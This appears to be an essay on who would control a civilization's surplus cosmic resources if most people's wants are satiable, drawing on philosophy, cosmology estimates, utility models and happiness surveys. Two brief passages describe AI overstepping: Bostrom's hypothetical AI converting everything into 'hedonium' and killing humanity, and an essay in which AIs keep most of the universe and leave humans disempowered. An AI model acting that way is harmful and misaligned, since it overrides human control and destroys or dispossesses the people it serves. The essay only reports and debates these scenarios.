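# Who directs surplus resources when most people's preferences are satiable

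## What is the argument that the surplus goes to whoever wants it most?

Philosophers who study the long-run future have asked what would happen if a civilization became able to use its cosmic resources, the matter and energy it could reach in other star systems and galaxies. Most people could probably live as well as they can imagine on a tiny part of these resources. The surplus is whatever remains after everyone has satisfied the wants that are easy to satisfy. According to one argument, the surplus would go to the people who still want more, however few they are.

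Much of the argument's appeal comes from a bargain in which nobody seems to lose. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe it in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, and would get most of what they could hope for from a society like today's, without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the greatest sum of wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, each group gets a future very close to the best possible one by its own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could bring this about even if one group were much smaller than the other.

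In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom also preferred to set aside the Milky Way as a preserve for humans, animals and their descendants, and to leave the rest of the universe for pleasure. He was considering an AI that sets out to do what is morally right and concludes that this means maximizing the balance of pleasure over suffering. It would convert everything it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and humanity would probably die in the process. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes and disputes Bostrom's passage.

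### The steps

The bargain works because the two sides have different kinds of preferences. A preference is satiable if a finite amount of resources can fully or nearly satisfy it. A preference is linear if twice the resources are always worth twice as much. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob values books because he finds it useful to be well read. A good library satisfies him, and a second copy of it would add almost nothing. Alice wants to own as many books as possible, including books she will never open. Her preference is linear if her ten-thousandth book is worth as much to her as her first.

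Under a linear preference, *x* units of resources have a value of *ax*, for some fixed *a*. Under a satiable preference, value has a ceiling, and some finite amount of resources is enough to get close to it. Many preferences lie between the two. For example, if every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, value grows without limit, but a million more units add little for someone who already has a great deal.

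With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A civilization comes to command resources vastly greater than those people use today.
2. Most people's wants are satiable, and a small part of those resources fills them.
3. Some people, or other agents, have wants that are linear or close to linear.
4. Those who want more can take resources that others leave unused, or get them from others by exchange.
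5. Therefore the people or agents with the least satiable wants come to direct most of the resources.

"Whoever wants it most" is a loose summary of the argument, because strength of feeling matters less than how much someone who already has a great many units still values the next one. A thirsty person wants water badly but stops after a litre or two. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept a conditional version of the conclusion, that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will serve the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. The same shift can happen within one person, whose spending moves toward unfilled wants as their wealth grows, so the "minority" need not be a separate group.

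### How much there is

Premise 1 rests mostly on astronomy. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the Sun's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and human power use at about 12 trillion watts, so the Sun gives off more than thirty trillion times the power humanity was using when he wrote. Only a tiny fraction of that light strikes the Earth, but Carl Shulman estimated in an interview with Rob Wiblin that collecting 5 or 10 per cent of that fraction would supply about a million watts per person. A human body runs on about a hundred watts.

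Including other galaxies multiplies these figures again, but only some galaxies can be reached. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a signal that leaves Earth today can never reach the most distant ones. Ord calls the region it could reach the "affectable universe". This region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can in principle observe now. Bostrom's passage leaves a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, which is more than this estimate allows. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable, and later writers have used both numbers.

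| Estimate | Speed at departure | Furthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | speed of light | 16.5 | about 20 billion |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 760 million |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million |

The two counts differ for two reasons. First, Ord calculates how far light could get, while Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how far a probe could get if it coasts after launch. A coasting probe loses speed as space expands, so even one that starts at 99 per cent of light speed covers only a little more than half of Ord's volume. Second, they differ on what counts as a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord uses a later survey that implies about 400 billion.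 These two choices, rather than any dispute about physics, account for nearly all of the gap.

Reaching other galaxies seems to require relatively little energy, given technology that does not yet exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a swarm of collectors around the Sun and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build whatever else it needs on arrival. Their most energy-intensive design for that machine would need about six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes to every galaxy in range. With a 500-tonne machine, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still a short time by astronomical standards. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range, so a civilization would have time to debate who gets what.

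All of this depends on the standard cosmological model. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts this earlier work as showing that intergalactic settlement is feasible, but warns that a change in cosmology could alter the scenario dramatically. Ord also cautions that his limits may not apply if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating.

In the bargain over the Milky Way, the majority would keep only about a billionth of the starlight in the affectable universe, by Ord's estimates. But the galaxy has some 250 billion stars, or about thirty for each person now alive, so someone with ordinary wants might accept.

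### Where it could fail

Revising the estimates is unlikely to overturn the premise of vast resources. Ord estimates that a top speed of a tenth of light speed would cut the reachable matter to about a thousandth, which would still leave millions of galaxies. Alien civilizations may already hold some of them. A more complete failure, such as extinction or a permanent inability to leave Earth, would make the premise false. A civilization that never left the solar system would still have around two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough for a smaller version of the same argument.

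The claim that most wants are satiable is much more open to objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a selfish preference can coherently be linear. Someone might value two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or want more and more copies of themselves, or collect galaxies. People may also care about positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on having more than others have, and a contest over who has the largest galactic art installation has no natural end. If such wants are common, the majority will keep competing for resources, leaving little or no surplus. Whether people run out of things to want for themselves is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

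Even if every individual is easy to satisfy, this premise could also fail because the population grows. After forty doublings, there would be roughly as many people as stars in the affectable universe, taking the middle of Ord's range for the number of stars, and their modest shares would add up to everything. The argument therefore requires both that people are satiable and that there is some limit on how many of them there will be, or at least on how many have a right to a share.

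The easiest premise to grant is that someone has linear wants, since a handful of such people would be enough. If nobody had such wants, the surplus might lie idle, or whatever spreads fastest might take it over without anyone having decided that it should. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the second possibility seriously. In that future, competition and selection, rather than anyone's considered wishes, would determine how the galaxies were used.

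Most of the difficulty is in explaining how the minority would acquire the surplus through trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he ends up with most of the coins because most owners would rather have his money. Museums and some sentimental owners refuse to sell. For galaxies, the parties would probably trade claims, meaning recognized rights to shares of resources that nobody has yet reached or used. MacAskill (2025) writes in a note in *Better Futures*, a collected edition of the essays, that most of the bargaining would happen before widespread settlement, so the parties would be trading options and other contracts.

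For such a market to exist, somebody must recognize the claims and allow their owners to sell them. But a majority could vote to ban uses of distant galaxies that it dislikes, even if it had no use for those galaxies itself. A small ruling group could keep everyone else out of the bargaining. Some parties might also extort resources by threatening to do things that others find abhorrent, in which case the surplus would go to the most ruthless bargainer. Whether any of this happens depends on what people and institutions decide, possibly quite early.

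The conclusion also depends on the minority having some wealth, labour or power to offer, or being able to reach unowned resources and keep them. The premises leave this vague. If a single ruler with modest tastes owned everything, the people with linear wants would get only what the ruler chose to give them. The coin collector has an easy time because he has no rival. A second collector would drive up the price, and the argument does not establish which of the two would win.

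### Shares of people and shares of resources

If the argument is right, the number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to how much of the universe will reflect it. One person in a million is about 8,000 people today. They would barely affect a worldwide vote on what to do with other galaxies, but in the bargain over the Milky Way they could get all but a billionth of the resources while everyone else felt well served. An accurate survey of what humanity wants from the future could therefore still be a bad forecast of how most matter will be used.

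The make-up of the minority therefore matters a great deal. Total utilitarians are the usual example because they tend to write about the subject, but the premises don't require the minority to have moral motives. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the preferences that win "may not be altruistic at all". If a few thousand people with linear preferences changed their minds, this could affect the use of distant galaxies more than if billions of people who are content with one galaxy changed theirs.

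This is a prediction, and it leaves open whether the outcome would be good or fair. Bostrom's preserve, by contrast, was a preference. He thought it was consistent with giving morality great weight, since the AI could achieve nearly as great a good "in fractional terms" while sparing humanity. Häggström disagrees. He argues that the other galaxies have the same fate whether or not the Milky Way is spared, so their fate cannot justify sparing it. If the preserve holds 10²⁴ flourishing beings where 10⁴⁵ happier ones could have lived, then on the utilitarian premise the decision to keep it is worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth. He likens the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström says he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he denies that it is consistent with taking utilitarian morality seriously.

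His objection also applies to the original bargain. Both sides get nearly everything they want only if one measures each side's result as a share of its own maximum. For someone with a linear preference, a single galaxy is an enormous loss even though it is a negligible fraction of the total.

The majority might also object to this division. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar one with AI systems in the utilitarians' place. Humans survive and live as well as a sliver of the reachable universe allows, while the AIs keep the rest. The essay treats this as a grave loss for humanity because matter is finite. A small allotment limits how large a mind can grow and, in the very distant future when usable resources run down everywhere, how long people and their civilizations can last. Even a galaxy may be too little for someone who hopes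 to live for trillions of years.

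## Why would extra wealth flow to wants that never fill up?

The last step of the argument is that, because some wants never fill up, most resources will serve them. The reasoning is ordinary economics and is easiest to follow in one person's budget.

### One person's budget

Suppose a woman has wealth *W* and splits it between her own consumption, *c*, and a cause, *x*. The cause can be anything she would like there to be more of, such as happy lives, forests or statues of herself. Her utility, a number for how well she does by her own standards, is

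ln(*c*) + *a*·*x*

The first part is a natural logarithm, so each doubling of her consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69. The second part is linear, and *a* is a small fixed number that stands for how much she cares about the cause.

Her marginal utility, the benefit she gets from one more unit, is 1/*c* for consumption and always *a* for the cause. Another unit of consumption is worth more to her until *c* reaches 1/*a*, so she gives the cause nothing before then. After that, giving a unit to the cause is worth more to her, so her consumption stays at 1/*a* and the cause gets the remaining *W* − 1/*a*. The cause's share of her wealth is 1 − 1/(*aW*), which approaches 1 as *W* grows.

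With *a* equal to one millionth, the split looks like this:

| Wealth | Own consumption | Cause | Share to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 10 million | 1 million | 9 million | 90% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 999 million | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 999,999 million | 99.9999% |

At a wealth of 1 million, her spending shows no sign that she cares about the cause. If she cared a thousand times less, the cause would get nothing until she had a billion, but it would still get 99.9 per cent once she had a trillion. The strength of the want affects when her spending shifts to the cause, but has almost no effect on the share the cause eventually gets. The Sun's output is roughly twenty trillion times humanity's power use today. If her wealth grew by that factor, a want too weak to affect her spending until she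 was a billion times richer than today would still end up with more than 99.99 per cent of it.

In this model, she never stops wanting to consume more. She would enjoy a second million, and she stops at the first only because she has a better use for the money.

A weak want attracts most of the extra wealth only if the competing wants fill up. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) has a similar model with a square root in place of the logarithm. Each person values spending *x* dollars on food, shelter and personal luxuries at √*x*, and values simulated copies of herself at 0.025 per dollar without limit. The marginal utility of the first kind of spending, 1/(2√*x*), drops to 0.025 at $400, so she spends $400 on it and the rest on copies, whether she has $10,000 or $100 trillion. She also values new civilizations full of flourishing people, at five trillionths per dollar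 without limit. Acting alone, she never spends anything on those, however rich she becomes, because the value of copies is also linear and always higher per dollar.

### Which want's returns fall faster

The result changes if the cause has diminishing returns too. Suppose her utility is ln(*c*) + *k*·ln(*x*). The marginal utilities are 1/*c* and *k*/*x*, which are equal when *x* = *kc*. The cause then gets *k*/(1 + *k*) of her wealth, however much she has. If *k* is one ninth, she gives a tenth whether she has a million or a trillion.

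More generally, let the marginal utility of consumption *c* be *c*⁻ʳ and that of spending *x* on the cause be *k*·*x*⁻ˢ. The exponents *r* and *s* measure how quickly marginal utility falls as spending rises. The exponent is 0 for linear utility, ½ for a square root and 1 for a logarithm. She sets the two marginal utilities equal, which makes *c* proportional to *x* raised to the power *s*/*r*. If *s* is smaller than *r*, consumption grows more slowly than spending on the cause, and the cause's share tends to one as wealth grows. If the exponents are equal, the shares are fixed. If *s* is larger, the cause's share tends to zero. When utility is *c*ᵖ + *k*·*x*ᵠ, with *p* and *q* both between 0 and 1, the cause's share tends to one exactly when *q* is greater than *p*.

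*Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) derives the same three cases for households that value wealth for its own sake. When extra wealth loses its appeal more slowly than extra consumption does, the fraction of its wealth that a household consumes falls toward zero as the household gets richer.

The next table keeps utility from consumption logarithmic and varies the utility function for the cause. In the last three rows, the weight on the cause is chosen so that the cause gets a tenth of the money when wealth is 1 million.

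| Marginal utility of the cause | Share at 1 million | Share at 1 billion | Share at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant (*a* = one millionth) | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| falls as 1/√*x* | 10% | 91% | 99.7% |
| falls as 1/*x* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| falls as 1/*x*² | 10% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

A want can win without being linear if it fades more slowly than its rivals, and even a logarithmic want can meet that condition. The economist Christopher Carroll (2000) gives an example in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, where he tries to explain why the richest American households hold far more wealth than they would need to pay for their own future consumption. In his example, the marginal utility of consumption falls as 1/*c*², while wealth itself has a roughly logarithmic value, adjusted so that people save nothing until their wealth passes a threshold. Someone with five times the threshold wealth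 keeps 60 per cent of it unspent, and someone with ten thousand times the threshold keeps 99 per cent. Carroll points out that a modest liking for wealth is enough, provided it fades more slowly than the pleasure of consuming.

The smaller the gap between the exponents, the more a person's wealth must grow before their spending shifts toward the cause. If consumption has an exponent of 1 and the cause 0.9, wealth must grow about a billionfold before the cause's share rises from a tenth to a half. Cosmic resources might allow growth on that scale, but nobody would notice such a shift in data on living people. A small error in estimating either exponent could also reverse the prediction.

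As Americans grew richer, the share of their resources they spent on health rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) explain much of this rise by arguing that people satiate faster on consumption within a year than on extra years of life. In their basic model, lifetime utility is the number of years a person expects to live multiplied by the utility of each year. A third car adds little to a year in which a person already has two, but an extra year gives them more time to enjoy everything. Hall and Jones project that the best share for health would probably pass 30 per cent by the middle of this century. Medical technology and insurance could also account for some of the rise, but they note that the share has grown in almost every advanced country, under very different ways of paying for care.

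Their model also shows that tastes alone don't make the health share rise. Money must also keep buying more life. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would eventually stop growing, however much people wanted to live longer. The same goes for any cause. Someone may value happy lives linearly and still face diminishing returns to resources if each further life costs more to create than the last.

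It is also possible that people do not weigh uses of money against each other in this way at all. Forethought observes that people very rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. They behave more as if they had set aside a fixed fraction for good causes. A person like that would give the same fraction of a galaxy as of a salary, and extra wealth would not lead her to spend a larger share on any particular want.

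Forethought suggests that this pattern could come from modelling a person as two inner parties that bargain over her money, one caring only about private goods and the other only about shared ones. Such models usually use Nash bargaining, which picks the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. If both parties have power-law utilities, the split is the same at every level of wealth. If the first party's utility is logarithmic and the second's is linear, the second party's share grows slowly with wealth. With gains measured from one unit of consumption, that share rises from about 92 per cent at 1 million to 96 per cent at 1 trillion. Changing *a* doesn't affect the split, because multiplying one party's utility by a constant leaves the bargain unchanged.

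I would not put much weight on any one of these formulas.

They do agree that where the money goes depends on how quickly one want fades compared with another, not on great wealth alone.

### One person and many people

As a person gets richer, her spending shifts toward her slow-fading wants. This happens even if nobody gives or sells anything to anyone else, as long as she can spend what she has. The claim that a minority will direct most of the surplus requires further assumptions.

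Suppose everyone has the same wealth, one person in a thousand has the linear want from the first table, and the other 999 care only about ln(*c*). When each has a trillion, the person with the linear want puts 99.9999 per cent of her wealth into the cause. The cause still gets just under 0.1 per cent of all wealth, and its share can never exceed 0.1 per cent, however rich everyone becomes. The others keep spending everything on themselves because doubling *c* again is always worth something to them.

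For the cause to get more, the 999 would have to sell resources, give them away or leave them unclaimed. They will sell only if the minority can offer something they prefer, which depends on markets and bargaining power. They will give only if they care at least slightly about the minority's aims, in which case they have a small *a* of their own. They will leave resources unclaimed only if having more is worth less to them than the trouble of claiming it. That would be true if their wants had a firm ceiling, but it might not be if their wants were logarithmic.

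Much therefore depends on how common weak, slow-fading wants are. If nearly everyone has one, most resources could shift to these wants without any trade, and the uses of distant galaxies would reflect secondary wishes that ordinary people hardly act on today. If such wants are rare, the outcome depends almost entirely on exchange, gifts and unclaimed resources.

The number of owners also matters, because each has personal wants to fill first. If eight billion people shared wealth equally and all had the linear want with *a* equal to one millionth, the cause would get nothing until their combined wealth passed eight quadrillion. A single owner of everything would start funding it at one million. In Forethought's dollar example, one person who owns all $100 trillion spends $400 on personal goods, whereas ten billion people with $10,000 each spend $4 trillion on them. With power-law utilities,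 splitting a given amount of personal spending among *N* people multiplies its marginal utility by *N*¹⁻ᵖ, which is a thousand for a million people and a square root. Wealth therefore starts to fund slow-fading wants at a lower total when fewer people own it, but the wants it funds are those owners' wants.

### The winning want need not be altruistic

Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce the mechanism as a reason for optimism about altruism. Once AI can do all human work, they expect society's decision-makers to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Self-interested wants usually have steeply diminishing returns, while the returns to altruistic ones diminish more slowly or not at all. Someone that rich with even a weak preference for promoting the good would therefore want to spend almost everything on it. In a note, they write the utility function as *f*(*x*) + *y*,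 where *x* is self-interested goods, *y* is altruistic goods and *f* has diminishing returns. Economists call this form quasilinear, and the logarithmic model above is an example.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the winning preferences may not be altruistic, because the same formula favours any want whose value rises linearly with resources. That could be a desire for ever more shrines to oneself, or to promote an ideology that its holder has never examined. They also allow for wants with increasing returns, where each unit is worth more than the one before. They expect richer people to spend a larger share altruistically, but they do not think the argument shows that most resources will go to altruistic ends, and they cite the modest giving of today's billionaires as weak evidence against it.

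Both economic examples support this caution. In Hall and Jones's model, the want that grows with wealth is for a longer life for oneself. Carroll argues that love of money, status, power and philanthropy lead to virtually the same saving behaviour, so his model fits a miser as well as a benefactor. So even with evidence that rich people have some slow-fading want, we could predict little about what they would do with a galaxy.

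### Bargaining before and after people are rich

The same people can also reach different agreements depending on when they negotiate. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if Nash bargaining took place now, people with quasilinear utility might get most of what they want from goods they quickly have enough of. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods. They then bargain only over the linear part of their utility, where each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last, so a modest offer won't satisfy them.

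In the model from the start, suppose the woman with *a* equal to one millionth bargains over a pot of 10 million with a man whose only want is linear. If she already has a million for herself, the Nash rule splits the pot equally. If she has only 1,000, she gets about 2 million and he gets 8 million, because her first million is worth so much to her that she gains a lot from a deal even when he keeps most of the pot.

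With a pot of a billion, however, she gets 49.7 per cent if she bargains while poor and 50 per cent if she bargains while rich. Her linear want dominates in both cases, because she can foresee what she would do with the money. On these assumptions, the timing matters a lot only when the pot is not much larger than the amount that fills her personal wants. For cosmic resources, it would matter a lot only if her linear want were very weak or she did not yet take it into account.

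Ignorance may give people a better reason to bargain early. In another note, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that nobody now knows what they would want after long reflection, so people today would bargain behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, without knowing which side of the deal they will be on. They might agree now to follow the results of some widely endorsed way of reflecting, but refuse once they have reflected and know what they would lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues against the common view that lasting agreements should wait until people know more. Some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain, so waiting would eliminate them.

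## Do people run out of things to want for themselves?

The argument works only if most people lose interest in having more for themselves long before the galaxies run out. Psychologists have asked people how much money they want and have measured how happy people are at different incomes. Nobody in these studies was nearly as rich as people would be in this scenario, so applying the results to galaxies is a large extrapolation.

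### How much money people ask for

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Respondents chose among hypothetical lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every prize had the same odds, so nobody had a reason to pick a smaller one for a better chance of winning (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*).

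In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. One million dollars is not a lavish sum. In an example from Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life?*, it comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. Between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, chose the top prize.

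Anyone who chose $10 million turned down ten thousand times as much money at no extra cost. This seems to go beyond diminishing returns, because even someone with logarithmic utility would always take the larger prize. But people may have feared what a fortune would do to their families or disliked looking greedy, and they had little reason to think hard about a hypothetical prize. They were also imagining lives of ordinary length and things that money can buy now.

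The people who took the top prize tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence. Some may have wanted the money for a cause, and some might have been content with $100 billion, the largest sum on offer. Still, if even a tenth of humanity wants without limit, that is 800 million people. The survey suggests that the utilitarians in the Milky Way bargain would also face a very large number of people who want as much as they can get, often for themselves.

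Economists answered Bain and Bongiorno by citing earlier work by Richard Easterlin, as Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. Easterlin used an American survey, run from 1975 to 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, so people stay about two goods short however much they earn. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno analyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that those with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial proportion of people had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

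Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. The objection is fair, but it counts against Easterlin's conclusion too. A fixed list also leaves out wants for things nobody has invented yet. The share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for money can change within a generation.

### Whether happiness levels off

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across about 1.7 million answers, average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income,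 and just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. This means that a rise in household income from $20,000 to $60,000 goes with the same increase in happiness as a rise from $60,000 to $180,000.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose happiness hardly rose once incomes passed $100,000. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The yes-or-no questions behind the 2010 result distinguished unhappy people from the rest, but not happy people from very happy ones.

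The effect is small, however. Median happiness at $15,000 and at $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. The data cover only about six doublings, because Killingsworth had few people with incomes above $500,000 and pooled them into one group. Humanity's power use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output. If each doubling added 1.2 points, the total gain would be more than 50 points, which would put a typical person, who already scores above the midpoint, past the top of the scale. So either the gain per doubling shrinks at some point, or the scale stops measuring what it measures today.

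Killingsworth later compared the life satisfaction of the American workers in his sample with that of two groups of rich people from older surveys. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* reports that people with low incomes averaged just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthy groups scored close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

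This comparison joins surveys from different decades and countries, some of which recorded income and others wealth. The richer group was 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) supplied the other group, 2,129 people in 17 countries. Within that group, satisfaction barely rose with wealth, averaging between 5.79 and 5.97 out of 7 at every level from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. If it had kept climbing as it does among ordinary earners, the richest would have been more than half a point ahead. In *Yes, money can buy happiness*, Killingsworth told CBS News that it was "hard to say" whether happiness eventually levels off. None of these studies shows that the money caused the happiness, since happier people may also earn more.

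Donnelly and colleagues also asked a second sample of 2,026 millionaires how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point out of ten. The most common answer, from 37 per cent, was that no increase would. Those who thought money could help, and were not already near the top of the scale, then said how much wealth would make them perfectly happy. They most often said ten times what they had, and the pattern was much the same however rich they already were. Wanting a similar multiple at every level of wealth is roughly what we would expect if utility were logarithmic.

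The happiness studies are hard to reconcile with the lottery survey. Going from $10 million to $100 billion takes about 13 doublings. By Killingsworth's line, that would add about 16 points of happiness, three times the difference between households on $15,000 and $250,000. Yet most people declined the larger prize. The comparison is rough, because the prize is wealth and the line concerns income. Still, either people misjudge what would make them happy or the line does not extend that far. What people would choose matters more for how the galaxies are used than what would make them happy, at least until someone persuades them that they would be happier with more.

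If the logarithm did hold at every scale, the Milky Way bargain would look worse to the majority. The galaxy's starlight is very roughly a trillion trillion times humanity's present power use, which is 80 doublings. The rest of the affectable universe would add another 30. By keeping only the Milky Way, the majority would get a little under three-quarters of what they would gain from having the whole affectable universe, though the bargain was supposed to give them nearly all of it.

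### Wanting more than other people have

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. He thought absolute needs might soon be met, but that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable" because they rise with the general standard of living. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. Rich countries have grown by about that much, yet a full-time job still takes far longer than fifteen hours a week. Perhaps people have more absolute needs than he thought, or relative needs matter more, or few employers offer such short weeks.

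Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to test directly whether people care how much they have relative to others. According to Harvard Magazine, they offered a choice between a world where you have twice as much as other people and one where you have twice as much as in the first world but less than everyone else. When the good was income, 48 per cent rejected the second world, even though everyone in it was richer.

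The bargain over the Milky Way has the same structure. It would make the majority vastly richer than people are today but leave them far behind whoever takes the other galaxies. If nearly half of them cared about rank in this way, many would refuse the deal even though they had no use for the galaxies they were giving up.

Surveys of this kind find that rank matters more for some goods than for others. In *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024), respondents in Germany gave the most positional answers about household income and their children's IQ. Swedish respondents cared a great deal about their relative standing in income and cars but much less in leisure and car safety, according to research quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

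Sceptics doubt that the answers reflect what people want. The essay *People barely care about relative income* points out that people can feel richer than their neighbours by moving to a poorer area, but almost nobody moves for that reason. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that responses depend on how researchers design the survey. These objections probably reduce the 48 per cent, but not to zero. Moving also means giving up friends, schools and sometimes safety, so people could care about rank and still choose not to move.

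Solnick's later research found that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", as the University of Vermont put it. Two neighbours cannot both be ahead, even slightly, so whenever one regains the lead, the other needs more.

A simple model shows how much wealth such a contest could absorb. Suppose two equally rich rivals each get utility ln(*c*) from their own consumption *c*, plus *k* times their share of the pair's total spending on the contest. If each does the best they can given what the other spends, each puts *k*/(4 + *k*) of their wealth into the contest. With *k* equal to 1, this is a fifth, whether each owns a house or a galaxy. If the pleasure of extra consumption fades faster than it does with a logarithm, the contest's share rises toward all of their wealth as they get richer. Because they end up level either way, both would gain from agreeing to spend less. They could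 also compete at something that takes few resources, such as chess.

### Wealth as an end in itself

People who value wealth for itself, as Carroll thinks the rich do, can keep wanting more without competing with anyone. Keynes called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He hoped a richer society would stop admiring it, but he expected many people to keep pursuing wealth blindly.

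People with this taste might hold claims to galaxies without using or selling them. Part of the surplus would then serve nobody's vision of the future, utilitarian or otherwise. Carroll's evidence comes from the richest American households, many of whom presumably got rich partly because they wanted money more than most people do, so it gives little reason to think the taste is common. But the people who have it may already own a large share of all wealth.

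### Living longer

The desire for a longer life is perhaps the self-interested want most likely to be linear in resources. Luxuries have steeply diminishing returns, since doubling the size of a mansion adds little, but an argument from July 2026 holds that years of life may be different. A mind runs on usable energy, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. Their owner could therefore live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one galaxy. On this view, people with small shares die sooner, which is a much more serious loss than having fewer luxuries.

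The proportion seems right if a year of life always takes the same amount of energy and nobody finds a way around the second law of thermodynamics. But the lifespans are hard to imagine. Someone who could store all the light the Sun will emit over its roughly ten billion years, and live on a million watts, would have enough for about 4 × 10³⁰ years. A person who wants a second galaxy for this reason must care today about years that come after she has used up every star in the first.

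Most people give less weight to benefits that are further in the future, which economists call time discounting. The table shows how many years at full weight a lifespan is worth to someone deciding now, assuming every year is equally pleasant.

| How much the future counts | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Year *t* has weight 1/(1 + *t*/100) | 240 | 921 | 1,612 |
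| Discount of one millionth a year | 1,000 | 632,000 | 1 million |
| Discount of 1% a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Any constant discount rate makes the want for a longer life satiable. At 1 per cent a year, an endless life is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years. Even at one part in a billion, the light of a single star would be far more than enough to satisfy it. In the second row, the discount rate shrinks over time, and the value of a longer life grows logarithmically. Only someone who does not discount at all has a linear want.

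However, people discount future benefits partly because they might die before receiving them, and this reason would weaken if they became very hard to kill. A person in her billionth year may also want the next billion years as much as she wanted the first. So even if discounting leads her to sell distant years today, she might not be content when her years run out.

The proportion may also fail for other reasons. A mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and repeated years may be worth less to her. If she enlarges her mind to avoid this, each year uses more energy, and her lifespan grows more slowly than her resources. A society might also guarantee everyone the same lifespan, and then owning more galaxies would not lengthen her life.

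### Copies, monuments and collections

Someone might instead want many copies of herself, running as software. How many she wants depends on what they are for. A few are enough for insurance, because if each of nine copies has an independent one-in-ten chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all nine is one in a billion. If she regards the copies as other people, their pleasures do not benefit her, though she may still want them to exist, in the way that many people want descendants.

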